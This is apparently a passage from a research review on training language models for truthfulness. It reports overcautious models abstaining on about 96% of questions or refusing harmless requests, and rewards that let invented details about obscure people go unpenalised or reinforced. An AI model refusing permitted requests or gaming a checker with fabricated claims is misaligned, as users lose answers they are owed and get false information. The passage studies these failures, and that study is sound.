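Every truthfulness repair described here depends on an answer key or on evidence that a program can consult, and the quality of the checker matters as much as the reward. When TruthRL replaced its language-model grader with a rule-based one, the model abstained on about 96% of questions and got almost none right. A strict rule probably rejects many correct answers for their wording, so the model learns that answering is rarely rewarded.

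Checking against documents can miss an invented detail about an obscure person, because the retrieved pages may not cover it. The reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* doesn't penalize such a claim, since nothing contradicts it. FSPO scores it as neutral, so training still reinforces it when the final answer is right. Yet models hallucinate most about rarely mentioned facts. For advice, forecasts and opinions, there may be no answer key, and developers must hope that caution learned on trivia carries over.

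Models can also become too cautious, abstaining or refusing too often. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) suggests that the wording of the safety data contributes to this problem. Models that learned only the reasons a request was harmful refused fewer harmless requests than models that also learned to state a refusal. The result held for datasets of 256 to 2,048 examples.

Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. TruthRL is one of the few fixes with results for larger models. It cut Llama 3.3 70B's wrong answers from 28.6% to 21.0%, while right answers stayed at about 51%. The gain is much smaller than in the 8-billion-parameter model, partly because the larger model made fewer errors to begin with.

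Many of the truthfulness experiments also began with base or instruct models, so they show how to add reasoning without losing abstention, but not how well the same rewards would repair a finished reasoning model. Commercial models such as gpt-5-thinking-mini show that a capable reasoning model can abstain often and selectively, but readers cannot tell from the published scores which part of the training taught them to do it.
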